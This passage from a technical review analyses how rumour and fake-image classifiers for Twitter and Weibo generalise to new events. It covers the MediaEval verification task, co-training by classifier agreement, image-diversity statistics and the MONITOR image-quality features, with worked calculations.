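independent tweets. The balanced training data had up to 3,540 fake tweets, or about 221 per image. With a mild correlation of 0.1, these are worth about 150 independent tweets. However many more tweets the team collected for the same 16 images, the figure could never rise above 16 / 0.1, or 160. Doubling the number of images would double that limit. More data is therefore a good cure if it means more pictures. Boididou and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and called for a much larger and more varied collection of fakes.

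The nine Boston scores do not show how much each of these problems contributed. Measuring that would require comparing feature values between the two events, which the paper does not do.

### One pair of events, in one direction

A hurricane and a bombing have little in common, so the Boston result may overstate how badly a classifier would do on an event more like the one it was trained on. The team did not run the reverse test, training on Boston and testing on Sandy, and had no second storm or attack for comparison.

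A test that trained a classifier on one hurricane and tested it on another would have to account for reused images. Boididou et al. point out that the same fake shark picture reappeared after hurricanes Matthew, Harvey and Irma.

The small test set adds uncertainty. A balanced Boston set would have 562 tweets, but they share 40 images. If the tweets were independent, a classifier with no ability would usually score within 4 points of 50 percent, and the best score of 58.78 percent would be clear evidence of some ability. In the extreme case where a classifier gets all tweets with the same image right or all of them wrong, the margin is about 15 points, and 58.78 percent is well within it. The experiment gives good evidence that accuracy falls sharply between these two events, but only weak evidence on whether the classifiers do better than chance on Boston.

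### Later tests on held-out events

Researchers who study the text of rumours have since repeated this kind of test on more events. Many use PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about rumours in nine breaking news events. *Estimating predictive uncertainty for rumour verification models* (2020) lists 2,410 conversations in it, which journalists labelled true, false or unverified. The usual test is leave-one-event-out cross-validation, which *All-in-one* (2018) describes as harder than a fixed split but closer to real use.

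The mix of labels in PHEME varies greatly between events. According to *PHEMEPlus* (2022), false rumours dominate the conversations about the Germanwings plane crash, and true ones dominate those about a shooting in Ottawa. Four of the nine events are small, and each consists of a single false or unverified rumour. A model's score on those four is weak evidence of whether it can tell true from false, because they contain hardly anything true.

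Two papers from 2021 reported results similar to the one from Boston. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* found that general-purpose language models often beat specialised detectors by a wide margin when training and test posts shared a topic, but were "very mediocre" on PHEME events left out of training. *True or False* trained models on each of five rumour collections and tested them on the other four. Performance fell steeply, to below random guessing.

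More varied training data helps. *On Unifying Misinformation Detection* (2021) first trained its model on several related tasks and datasets, without any PHEME data, and then ran the usual test on held-out events. The model was 16 and 25 percentage points more accurate than two earlier systems. We would expect this gain if changed inputs cause part of the problem.

Where a collection has no list of events, researchers can split it by date, training on older posts and testing on newer ones. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023) did this with five collections in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*. On Twitter15, which has four categories, the accuracy of a model that uses the network of replies fell from 83.8 percent with a random split to 41.5 percent with a split by date. Random guessing scored 24 percent. Across the collections, accuracy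 rose with the number of words the training and test posts shared.

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues trained and tested a neural network on only the images from 2,374 tweets. With a random split, its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.68. When it was trained on older tweets and tested on newer ones, the score fell to 0.51, the same as for random answers. They found that rumours with similar content usually came with similar pictures, for instance of a plane crash, so with a random split the network had trained on images similar to those in the test set.

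Some cues still worked on posts from a different date. On two Weibo collections, a model that received only the comments under a post was still up to 94 percent accurate. Comments on false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "really?", which mean much the same whatever the event. But this method works only after other users have exposed the rumour.

Training a classifier on earlier articles and testing it on later ones does not always reveal a shortcut. In Verma's collection, this barely changed how well the classifier ranked fakes above real articles, because all the real articles came from one news agency that had kept its house style.

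*Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) found no drop in performance when it held out different parts of a collection of 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers in turn. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect ones, and is less sensitive than F1 to the share of fakes.

| Held out for testing | Familiar articles | Held-out articles |
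|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| All articles about COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Less common topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Less common publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The model did slightly better on the pandemic, which was missing from its training data, than on the events it was trained on. The labels make this a different task from the Boston test, so the result is not a counterexample. Verhoeven and colleagues labelled every article by its publisher's reputation, a weak label, and the same publishers could appear in both the training and test sets of the COVID-19 split. They suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier news. A classifier that recognises unreliable publishers by their style can label articles about a new event without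 using any information about the event itself. Performance fell when publishers were held out of the training data, which prevented the classifier from relying on their familiar styles.

The same study supports the point about a few images representing a whole class. When the researchers trained only on the most prolific publisher in each category, the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar publishers grew from 0.1 to 0.5, even though they still had hundreds of thousands of training articles.

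*LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025) reports that detectors trained on pre-pandemic tweets generally did worse on tweets about COVID-19 than detectors trained on pandemic tweets. In *Reasoning through Evolution* (2026), detectors trained on celebrity gossip did noticeably worse on two other collections, one of them about politics. Large language models that had seen only a few examples held up better, plausibly because they had adjusted less to one set of stories.

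Such models may also benefit from prior knowledge, an advantage that would disappear with breaking news. Verhoeven and colleagues found that two reasoning models scored 0.46 and 0.52 on a sample of their articles, against 0.41 for their own classifier, but the models' written reasoning often drew on prior knowledge of the people and publishers in an article. *LiveFact* (2026) reduces this advantage by using recent news. It tested 18 language models on items from November 2025, and in one condition the models had to choose an answer before the event had happened. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was right 52 percent of the time in that condition and about 80 percent of the time in later ones.

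## The MediaEval verification task and adapting a classifier to a new event

MediaEval is a yearly campaign in which research groups test their methods on the same data. In 2015 and 2016 it included a task called Verifying Multimedia Use. Several researchers who worked on the Boston retest helped organise the task, and they used different events for training and testing from the start. They also entered a classifier that adapts to a new event by learning from some of its own predictions.

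### The task and its data

Each system received a tweet, its image or video, and a set of ready-made features, and had to label the tweet "fake", "real" or "unknown". *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2015* (Boididou, Andreadou and colleagues, 2015) defines a tweet as fake if its image or video does not represent the event the tweet refers to, and real if it does. Teams could use human help, such as looking up a picture on a trustworthy website, if this was fast enough for a newsroom.

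The organisers collected the data much as they had for the 2014 retest. They again started from pictures that news articles had confirmed or debunked, and they removed retweets. *Verifying Multimedia Use at MediaEval 2016* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes the second edition, for which the organisers paid online workers to find more manipulated pictures, each with a link to evidence. Somebody had therefore already exposed the fakes in the collection.

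| | 2015 development | 2015 test | 2016 development | 2016 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 11 | 6 | 17 | 35 |
| Real images and videos | 176 | 17 | 193 | 64 |
| Fake images and videos | 185 | 35 | 220 | 66 |
| Real tweets | 5,008 | 1,217 | 6,225 | 998 |
| Fake tweets | 7,032 | 2,564 | 9,596 | 1,230 |

Teams built their systems on labelled development events, and the organisers scored those systems on the test events. In 2015 the development data included Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombing, and the test data included the Nepal earthquake and a solar eclipse. The 2016 development data was the whole 2015 collection.

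This split is event-disjoint but lopsided. Of the 17 events from 2015, 12 have no real tweets, either because the story was a hoax or because the organisers found no real pictures. One fake video, listed as "Syrian Boy", appears in 1,786 tweets, which is 70 percent of the fake tweets in the 2015 test and 47 percent of all the test tweets.

The official metric was the F1 score for fake tweets. A system that called every tweet fake would have scored 0.81 in 2015 and 0.71 in 2016, so a score of 0.8 does not show that a method works.

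### The forensic features

The ready-made features described the tweet, the user and, for the first time in this line of tests, the image file. The organisers computed three kinds of forensic feature:

- **A map of double JPEG compression.** For each part of the picture, it gives the probability that JPEG has compressed it twice on the same grid of blocks. When somebody pastes an object into a photograph and saves it again, the background has usually gone through this twice and the pasted object has not.
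- **Estimated rounding steps from an earlier save.** JPEG describes each block as a mixture of simple patterns and rounds the strength of each one. The feature estimates how coarse the rounding was in an earlier compression whose grid does not line up with the present one, for the first six patterns.
- **Sensor noise**, or photo-response non-uniformity. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which leaves a faint fixed pattern in all its photographs. An inserted object interrupts the pattern.

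The organisers' own entry turned the maps into a short list of numbers. It treated the largest suspicious region as the "object" and the rest as background, then computed seven statistics for each, such as the mean and the maximum, from traces of the JPEG block grid. If the two sets of statistics differ, somebody may have pasted the object in.

These features cannot detect an old photograph with a false caption, and Twitter's image processing damages the traces they measure. In *Learning to Detect Misleading Content on Twitter* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2017), the team dropped them because they had not consistently improved results. The adapted classifier, like its predecessors from 2013 and 2014, therefore used no information about the picture.

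### How the classifier adapts

The 2017 paper takes its central idea from research on whether tweets express positive or negative opinions, where classifiers also perform poorly on unfamiliar subjects. A new event produces many posts, but few of them are labelled. If two classifiers that use different evidence agree on a post, their shared answer is probably right and can serve as a label.

1. The team trains one classifier on features of the tweet and another on features of the user, using past events. Each consists of nine random forests, trained on different samples with equal numbers of fake and real tweets, and the nine vote. This technique is called bagging.
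2. Both classifiers label all the posts from the new event.
3. Where they agree, the post keeps the agreed label for good.
4. The program takes whichever of the two did better in cross-validation on the past events, and retrains it. One version uses only the agreed posts, and another adds them to the old training data.
5. The retrained classifier decides the posts on which the first two disagreed.

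The method depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. If their accuracies are *a* and *b* and their errors are independent, the agreed labels are right with probability

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

On the official 2015 test, the tweet classifier was right 89.8 percent of the time and the user classifier 73.3 percent. The formula gives an accuracy of 96 percent on the posts where they agree. The measured accuracy was 94.8 percent, so their errors were close to independent.

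By the same formula, if both classifiers are right only 45 percent of the time on an event, the labels they agree on are right only 40 percent of the time. Retraining on those labels would reinforce the errors.

### An example with 100 posts

Suppose 100 posts arrive from a new event, and the classifiers perform as they did on the official 2015 test. Rounded to whole posts, the results are:

| | Posts | Tweet classifier right | Right after retraining |
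|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers agree | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Classifiers disagree | 30 | 23 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 89 | 90 |

Retraining gains one post. It can only change the 30 disputed posts, and the tweet classifier already had 23 of those right.

Both classifiers mislabel the other four posts they agree on. No later step reviews these posts, so the method can get at most 96 of the 100 right. They also enter the new training data with false labels. Four bad labels among 70 do little harm if they are scattered over unrelated posts, but errors often cluster around a picture. Suppose all four posts show the same old photograph of a collapsed building, and both classifiers label them real because established accounts posted them with sober captions. The retrained classifier then learns that posts like these are real. If three of the disputed posts show the same photograph and the retrained classifier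 now mislabels them too, the total falls from 90 to 87, which is worse than no retraining.

### Accuracy with and without retraining

The 2017 paper holds out each of the 17 events in turn. Accuracy on the 12 events without real tweets is hard to interpret, because always answering "fake" would score 100 percent. The table gives results for the four larger events that have both real and fake tweets, and for the official 2015 test. The second column is the score for always choosing the more common label.

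| Held out | Always the same answer | Tweet features | User features | Retrained on agreed posts | Retrained on old and agreed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy | 54% | 74.1% | 90.6% | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Boston bombing | 65% | 68.8% | 76.1% | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| Nepal earthquake | 74% | 82.3% | 47.6% | 81.9% | 83.1% |
| Solar eclipse | 51% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 71.1% |
| Official 2015 test | 68% | 89.8% | 73.3% | 90.7% | 90.5% |

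Retraining on the posts the two classifiers agreed on helped most on Boston, where it beat the better single classifier by 10 points. In an earlier test, classifiers trained only on Sandy were close to chance on Boston, but that test used different features and tweets.

On Sandy, retraining reduced accuracy on the disputed posts. The user classifier alone would have been right about 79 percent of the time, while the two retrained versions were right 58 and 63 percent of the time. The program probably retrained the wrong model. It chooses a model based on results from past events, where the tweet classifier was usually better, and it has no labels from the new event to correct the choice.

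On the Nepal posts, the user classifier did no better than chance, so its agreement with the tweet classifier did not make a label more reliable. The labels on which the two agreed were right 79 percent of the time, a lower accuracy than the tweet classifier had on all the posts.

Averaged over all the tests, retraining raised accuracy by about 4 points, from 88.3 percent for the tweet classifier to 92.1 percent. Bagging helped more, adding 10 points to the tweet classifier, and new features added 18. The new features included a readability score, the number of slang words, and reputation and popularity ratings for any website the tweet linked to.

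An extended version of the paper, *Detection and Visualization of Misleading Content on Twitter* (Boididou, Papadopoulos and colleagues), adds a simpler method for comparison, a single classifier that receives all the features at once. It also tests logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability. The first two columns of results are averages over the four events above.

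| Features and method | Four events: logistic regression | Four events: random forest | 2015 test: logistic regression | 2015 test: random forest | 2016 test: logistic regression | 2016 test: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 77.6% | 71.8% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| User only | 69.2% | 85.7% | 72.4% | 81.7% | 71.2% | 88.8% |
| Both, one classifier | 82.5% | 66.4% | 92.4% | 78.9% | 93.3% | 83.9% |
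| Retrained on agreed posts | 86.3% | 86.2% | 90.6% | 90.8% | 93.9% | 90.7% |
| Retrained on old and agreed posts | 82.5% | 86.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 90.6% |

On the 2015 test, plain logistic regression with all the features beat every retrained version, and on the 2016 test it came within a point of the best one. Retraining did better on the four single events, but even there a random forest with user features alone was only a point behind. Nobody would have known beforehand to choose that combination, since the same features gave 72 percent with logistic regression on the 2015 test. The retrained versions range from 82.5 to 93.9 percent in this table and the others from 66.4 to 93.3, so the main benefit of retraining seems to be protection against a bad choice of features or algorithm.

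The team also built a website that shows journalists how a tweet's features compare with those of known fakes. For a video falsely presented as the 2016 explosion at Brussels airport, the site showed that 63 percent of training tweets with no hashtags were fake. The paper treats this as partial justification for the verdict, but about 60 percent of all the training tweets were fake, so a lack of hashtags is very weak evidence that a tweet is fake.

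### Two rival methods

The study that supplied the earlier example of 500 trending images compared this method with two other entries from 2015, both of which use the fact that many tweets carry the same picture.

**Attribution to trusted sources.** Middleton (2015), in *Extracting Attributed Verification and Debunking Reports from Social Media*, starts from the view that the "wisdom of the crowd" is no use for suspicious pictures, and that one statement from a reliable source outweighs many from strangers. The program searches tweets for phrases such as "is a fake image" or "is totally genuine", and for attributions such as "via BBC News". It checks the names against a list of trusted and untrusted sources, which took under two hours to compile by hand. It then ranks all the claims about a picture, putting those by trusted authors first, then those attributed to trusted sources, then unattributed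 claims. If equally trusted claims conflict, the picture counts as fake, and if there is too little evidence the answer is "unknown".

In the 2015 test, every tweet this method called fake was fake, and it caught 72 percent of the fake tweets, for an F1 of 0.83. But it identified only 4 percent of the fake images. The two fake videos in the test data account for 1,847 of the 2,564 fake tweets, which is also 72 percent. Boididou and colleagues report that the method did well on both videos, so it may have caught almost no other fake tweets.

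The data puts this method at a disadvantage because the organisers had removed tweets that declare their own picture fake. A newsroom could still use it as an alert, but Middleton points out that somebody has to verify the picture first.

A team that included Jin and Cao treated all tweets with the same image or video as one topic. It averaged their features, which reduces the effect of unusual tweets, and trained a decision tree to estimate how likely the topic was to be fake. A second classifier then classified each tweet using the tweet's own features and this estimate. The approach assumes that posts on the same topic are usually all true or all false.

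The comparative study gives these F1 scores, to which the last row adds a calculation from the tweet counts:

| Method | Official 2015 test | Each 2015 event held out | 2016 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Same-topic agreement | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Retraining, with forensic features | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Classifier modelled on TweetCred | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
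| Calling every tweet fake | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.71 |

The last row has a range in the middle column because the score is 0.75 if all the tweets are pooled and 0.85 if each event counts equally. Either way, none of the three competing methods clearly beats it in that column. The 2017 paper reports 92 percent accuracy for retraining in the same arrangement, using a newer version without forensic features. Neither paper explains the difference.

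Retraining was the only one of the three to keep its score in 2016. Boididou and colleagues take this as evidence that it generalises, but Maigrot, Claveau and Kijak, who had also competed that year, reached a less favourable result in *Fusion-based multimodal detection of hoaxes in social networks* (2018). They rescored all the entries by groups of posts that share an image, which limits the influence of a few heavily shared pictures. Retraining was then right 74.4 percent of the time with forensic features and only 40.8 percent without them. A plain classifier with all the features reached 74.1 percent. Results varied widely between groups of events, with standard deviations of 35 to 39 points for these three entries, so small differences mean little. The drop to 40.8 percent without forensic features is harder to dismiss, and conflicts with Boididou and colleagues' view that these features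 make no consistent difference.

An entry by Maigrot and colleagues scored highest in the rescoring, at 84.3 percent. It looks for named news organisations and phrases such as "photographed by". It resembles Middleton's method, which did badly on the same data. Such methods succeed when at least one tweet about each picture names its source and the program recognises that source.

### The first posts of an event

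Both papers on retraining acknowledge that it can't start until there are a number of posts from the new event. In the first minutes of a story, the journalist has only the classifiers trained on past events. The researchers argue that posts about breaking news arrive so fast that the program would soon have enough.

Their experiments don't test this, because the program received all the test posts at once, including any from days after the event began, and could use a late post to help judge an early one. On the official tests it also pooled the agreed posts from several events and adapted to them together. The papers don't report how accuracy changes after 10, 100 or 1,000 posts, and leave experiments on an unfolding event to future work.

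The first posts about an event may also differ from later ones. If early posts come mainly from eyewitnesses and later ones from people passing on news reports, a classifier retrained on posts from the first hour could be out of date again by the evening. Retraining it repeatedly would help, provided that the two original classifiers are still usually right when they agree.

The extended paper argues that its method is more practical than grouping tweets by picture, because a journalist often finds an image that nobody else has shared yet. The original classifiers can judge such a tweet alone, but the retraining step may also benefit from shared pictures. In the "Syrian Boy" test, every post, agreed or disputed, carries the same video, so the retrained classifier could just learn how people write about that video. A fairer test of adaptation would use disputed posts with different pictures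 from the agreed ones.

### A few hundred pictures

The 2016 development data has 15,821 tweets but only 413 different images and videos, or about 38 tweets for each. The test data adds another 130 images and videos. This repetition matters less for a classifier that uses the tweet text, since people describe the same picture in different words. For a model that receives only the picture, 38 tweets with the same photograph are close to one example. Cropped and recompressed copies add some variety but no new scenes.

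The real pictures are especially uniform, because 148 of the 193 come from Hurricane Sandy. A neural network could learn to associate storm damage with real pictures and the Sochi Olympics with fake ones, since all 26 pictures from Sochi are fake. Neither association would help it classify pictures from another storm or Olympics.

Maigrot and colleagues note that all tweets with the same picture have the same label, a bias that comes from how the organisers built the collection. A network could therefore learn every label by memorising the 413 pictures, and testing it on a random split of the tweets would mostly measure memorisation. The official split avoids this problem as long as no picture appears under more than one event.

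Without the two videos, the 2015 test has only 50 images. A model that classifies 35 of them correctly has an accuracy of 70 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Counting tweets makes the test look larger than it is. Eleven real photographs from Nepal account for more than half of the remaining 1,934 tweets, so how a model classifies a few images could change its accuracy by many points.

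The team that used same-topic agreement also tried image features, including resolution and how often a picture had been shared, but left them out because they made its results worse. Later researchers still used the collection to train models that combine text and pictures, although a model can do well on it using only one of them.

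## Image statistics of whole news events on Weibo

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Novel Visual and Statistical Image Features for Microblogs News Verification*, classified whole news events. Their method takes all the Weibo posts about a story, compares the attached pictures with one another, and labels the story as a whole true or false. A detector that classifies one tweet at a time doesn't use the other pictures of the same story.

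The hypothesis is that a false story circulates with fewer and less varied pictures than a true one. Cao and colleagues explain why in their 2020 chapter. Witnesses to a real bridge collapse photograph it from different places and post their pictures, but an invented collapse has no witnesses, so people keep reposting the few pictures that came with the story. There are exceptions, such as a true report of a verdict from a closed courtroom, which may circulate with a single portrait of the defendant.

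*Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2018), a survey by members of the same group, reports that earlier detectors had used very little information about pictures, often just whether a post had one. The 2017 paper used twelve image features. Five compare what the pictures show, and seven are mostly simple counts and ratios.

### Visual words and scene layout

To compare pictures, a program first has to turn them into numbers. Jin and colleagues used two methods.

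The first produces "visual words". The SIFT algorithm, which is similar to the SURF algorithm in the Boston retest, describes the distinctive points in each picture. The program then groups similar descriptions from the whole collection, and each group becomes one visual word. One word might correspond to the corners of windows and another to leaves, though nobody labels them. Each picture is then described by how often each visual word appears in it, as a text can be described by its word counts, with no record of where anything is.

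The second method, GIST, describes the layout of the whole scene. It divides the picture into a coarse grid and measures the strength of the edges in each cell, in several directions and at several sizes. A recompressed copy of a photograph has almost the same GIST description as the original. Two different streets lined with tall buildings may also have similar descriptions, so similar descriptions don't prove that one picture is a copy of the other.

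### The five visual features

The clarity score measures how far an event's pictures differ from the pictures in the whole collection. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Let *p*(*w*|all) be the share of visual word *w* in the whole collection and *p*(*w*|event) its share in the event. The formula in the 2020 chapter is

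clarity = Σ *p*(*w*|all) × log [*p*(*w*|all) / *p*(*w*|event)]

with the sum running over all visual words. Suppose there are only two words, each making up half of the collection. An event with the same mix scores 0. An event in which one word makes up 90 percent scores 0.51, using natural logarithms.

The result depends on which distribution comes first. With the event first, the same example gives 0.37. The printed formula also divides by zero whenever a visual word from the collection is missing from the event, which must happen often with small events. A programmer could avoid this by adding a small amount to every count, or by putting the event first, since the collection contains every word in the event.

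Jin and colleagues assumed that a true event would have a high clarity score because it has many original pictures specific to it. But a false story could score just as high, because a hundred copies of one picture also have a very unusual mix of visual words. The 2018 survey's summary of how the features differed between false and true events covers coherence, diversity and clustering but not clarity.

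The coherence score is the average similarity between two pictures from the event, measured with GIST. For *N* pictures it is

coherence = Σ sim(*i*, *j*) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where the sum covers every pair of different pictures, in both orders.

An average hides a lot, so the similarity histogram records the whole spread. It divides the range of similarities into *H* bins and gives the share of pairs in each:

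share in bin *h* = (number of pairs with a similarity in bin *h*) / *N*²

The *N*² pairs include each picture paired with itself, which always adds 1/*N* to the highest bin. This is a quarter of the histogram for an event with four pictures and half a percent for one with 200, so very small events look more repetitive than they are.

The diversity score gives more weight to popular pictures, on the assumption that these represent the event better. The program ranks the pictures by popularity, with the most popular first. The 2020 chapter gives this formula:

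diversity = Σ*ᵢ* (1/*i*) × Σ*ⱼ* (1 − sim(*i*, *j*)), with *i* from 1 to *N* and *j* from 1 to *i*

It adds up the differences between each picture and all those ranked above it, and divides by the picture's rank. The definition in the 2018 survey is different. There, a picture's diversity is its *smallest* difference from any picture ranked above it, and the event's score is a weighted average of these values. Apart from the division that turns a sum into an average, a formula that fits this wording is

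diversity = Σ*ᵢ* (1/*i*) × min*ⱼ* (1 − sim(*i*, *j*)), with *i* from 2 to *N* and *j* from 1 to *i* − 1

With the minimum, an exact copy of any higher-ranked picture adds nothing to the score, but with the sum it still adds something because it differs from the other pictures.

The clustering score is the number of groups the pictures form. Each picture starts as its own cluster, and the program keeps merging the two closest clusters. It measures the distance between clusters by their closest members, a rule called single-link. A chain of pictures can therefore form one cluster even if the first and last look nothing alike. The program discards very small clusters as outliers before counting. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance, which the survey presents as an advantage, but somebody still has to choose the distance at which merging stops.

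### Four pictures, calculated by hand

Suppose a story has four pictures, numbered by popularity. In one case they are all versions of a single photograph: the original, a recompressed copy, a slightly cropped copy and one with a caption across it. In the other case, four witnesses photographed different scenes. The similarities below are invented:

| Pair | Near-copies | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
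| 1 and 2 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Coherence is the average of each column, so it is 5.58 / 6 = 0.93 for the near-copies and 1.50 / 6 = 0.25 for the varied pictures.

For the printed version of diversity, each similarity is first subtracted from 1. The near-copies score

0.02/2 + (0.04 + 0.04)/3 + (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.12)/4 = 0.12

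and the varied pictures score

0.70/2 + (0.80 + 0.75)/3 + (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.80)/4 = 1.43

With the minimum instead of the sum, the scores are

0.02/2 + 0.04/3 + 0.10/4 = 0.05

and

0.70/2 + 0.75/3 + 0.60/4 = 0.75

Both versions separate these two cases easily. A harder case is a story with two different photographs, each posted twice, in the order A, B, A, B. If A and B have a similarity of 0.25, the results are:

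| | Near-copies | Two photographs, each posted twice | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Diversity with the sum | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Diversity with the minimum | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Clusters, before discarding small ones | 1 | 2 | 4 |

This story scores half as much as the varied one in the version with the minimum, and 70 percent as much in the version with the sum. Half seems right, since it has half as many photographs.

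### Counts, popularity and image type

The seven statistical features cover three aspects of the pictures:

- **Count** includes the total number of pictures in the event, the share of posts with at least one picture and the share with more than one.
- **Popularity** is the ratio of "hot" pictures, which have many reposts and comments, to all the distinct pictures in the event.
- **Image type** covers unusual formats. The main example is the share of "long" images, which are much longer in one direction than the other. On Weibo these are often screenshots of text or several pictures joined together.

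None of these requires any analysis of what a picture shows.

### 146 events

Cao (2015) describes the collection in *Real-Time News Verification System on Sina Weibo*, a talk about an earlier version of the group's system. The survey gives the same numbers of events and images for the tests of the 2017 features.

| | False events | True events |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 73 | 73 |
| Posts | 23,456 | 26,257 |
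| Images | 10,231 | 15,282 |
| Images per event | 140 | 209 |
| Images per 100 posts | 44 | 58 |

The last two rows, which follow from the others, support the claim that false stories come with fewer pictures. The survey also reports that pictures in false events were more coherent and less diverse, and formed fewer clusters.

The difference in the number of pictures could exaggerate the difference in diversity, because the printed formula produces a sum, which grows with each picture, rather than an average. If every picture differs from every other by the same amount, an event with 209 pictures scores 51 percent higher than one with 140. Using the minimum would reduce the gap to 9 percent, and taking an average would remove it. In a classifier that used the formula exactly as printed, the diversity score would largely duplicate the picture count.

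In the talk, Cao gives the accuracy of the 2015 system with and without images. The system combined separate scores for the posts' content, how they spread and the users who posted them. Its image model, ImageEnergy, preceded the 2017 features, so these figures show what images can add to classifying events but not how well the later features work. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

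| Information used | Accuracy | Events classified correctly, out of 146 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 74.0% | 108 |
| Content and spread | 78.7% | 115 |
| Content, spread and users | 80.1% | 117 |
| All of these and images | 86.3% | 126 |

Cao does not say how the group split the data. The accuracies correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of events out of 146, which suggests that the group tested each event once, as in cross-validation.

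Each example is a whole event, so no event appears in both the training and test data unless the collection lists one story twice. The 86.3 percent score therefore comes from events absent from training, unlike the 97 percent from Hurricane Sandy. Half the events are false, so guessing would score 50 percent.

However, the sample is small, so the margin of error on 126 correct answers out of 146 is about 6 percentage points either way. Images raised the number of correct answers by nine, but the talk reports only the totals, not how many errors the images corrected or introduced. If they corrected nine and introduced none, chance is a poor explanation. If they corrected 19 and introduced 10, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

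The false events came from news agencies' lists of the most notable fake news, and the true ones were prominent stories from Xinhua, China's state news agency, all from 2013 and 2014. A classifier might therefore partly learn to tell famous hoaxes from major official news. If the true stories included more earthquakes and public ceremonies, for example, they would have more witnesses and more varied pictures for that reason alone. A stricter test would pair each false story with a true one of the same kind, such as an invented bridge collapse with a real one.

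### What a verdict on a whole event leaves out

This method labels whole events rather than individual posts. That matters little when every post repeats one claim, as in Cao's example of a story about a kind girl and a homeless man in Shenzhen. It is a serious limitation for an event like Hurricane Sandy, when fake pictures of sharks circulated among thousands of genuine photographs. Because the storm was real and its pictures were varied, a classifier would probably label the whole event true, including the posts with fake shark pictures.

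Someone therefore has to separate the rumours from the larger event first. Cao counted 92 rumours that spread widely on Weibo in the first two days after flight MH370 disappeared. Each would need its own set of posts, with keywords that match that rumour and exclude other news about the flight.

The method also needs many posts about each event, and events in the collection have about 340 on average. The 2015 system took about 20 seconds to collect more than 600 posts about an event and another 10 to classify it, but it could only do this after people had written the posts. Cao tested the image model with posts from periods ranging from the first 8 hours of an event to the first 72. The 2018 survey notes that stories on social media often last less than three days, and describes the performance of early detection as inadequate.

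Image variety is a particularly weak clue at the start of an event. If the first ten posts about a real explosion all repeat one witness's photograph, the images have a coherence close to 1 and form a single cluster, just as they would for a hoax with one picture. The real event and the hoax begin to differ only when other witnesses post their own pictures, and by then a journalist may have found one of those witnesses.

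### Image quality and the MONITOR system

Image-quality measures need only one picture, so a classifier can apply them to a single post. Azri, Favre and colleagues (2021), in *MONITOR*, combined three such measures with features of the text and the user. They suggested that noise, blur and compression damage could help reveal false posts. This is plausible because old photographs often show damage from repeated uploading. But a genuine picture that spreads widely suffers the same damage, and a newly altered one may show no visible damage.

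Engineers designed these measures to predict how good a picture looks to people when there is no undamaged original for comparison:

- **BRISQUE** compares each pixel's brightness with the average and contrast of its surroundings. In undamaged photographs the results follow a typical bell-shaped curve, and blur or noise changes its shape. The program learned to turn these changes into a score from damaged pictures that people had rated. Lower scores mean better quality.
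- **NIQE** learned only from undamaged photographs. It measures how far a picture's statistics are from theirs, so it needs no human ratings.
- **PIQE** requires no training. It divides the picture into blocks, estimates the damage in those with visible detail and combines the results.

MONITOR also uses four statistics similar to those of Jin and colleagues: the number of pictures in the event, the share of tweets with several pictures, the ratio of pictures to tweets, and the ratio of the most widespread picture to all distinct ones. MONITOR labels individual tweets, but these four of its seven image features require a collection of posts about the event, so a journalist with only the first tweet about an explosion could calculate just the other three, which are quality scores.

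The team tested MONITOR on the MediaEval tweets and on FakeNewsNet, a collection of tweets about stories that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and GossipCop had judged. They repeated the results in a longer article, Azri, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Rumor Classification through a Multimodal Fusion Framework and Ensemble Learning*, which gives these accuracies:

| Algorithm | MediaEval: text and user | MediaEval: image | MediaEval: all | FakeNewsNet: text and user | FakeNewsNet: image | FakeNewsNet: all |
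|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 67.3% | 63.2% | 74.6% | 69.9% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.7% | 60.8% | 79.1% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 75.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.0% | 69.3% | 79.4% | 65.8% | 59.5% | 77.1% |
| Random forest | 74.7% | 65.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 65.2% | 88.9% |

Image features alone did worse than text and user features in every case, but adding them always helped. The 2023 article then combines the four algorithms through stacking, in which another model learns how much weight to give each one's predictions. Stacking raised accuracy to 98.4 percent on MediaEval and 93.6 percent on FakeNewsNet.

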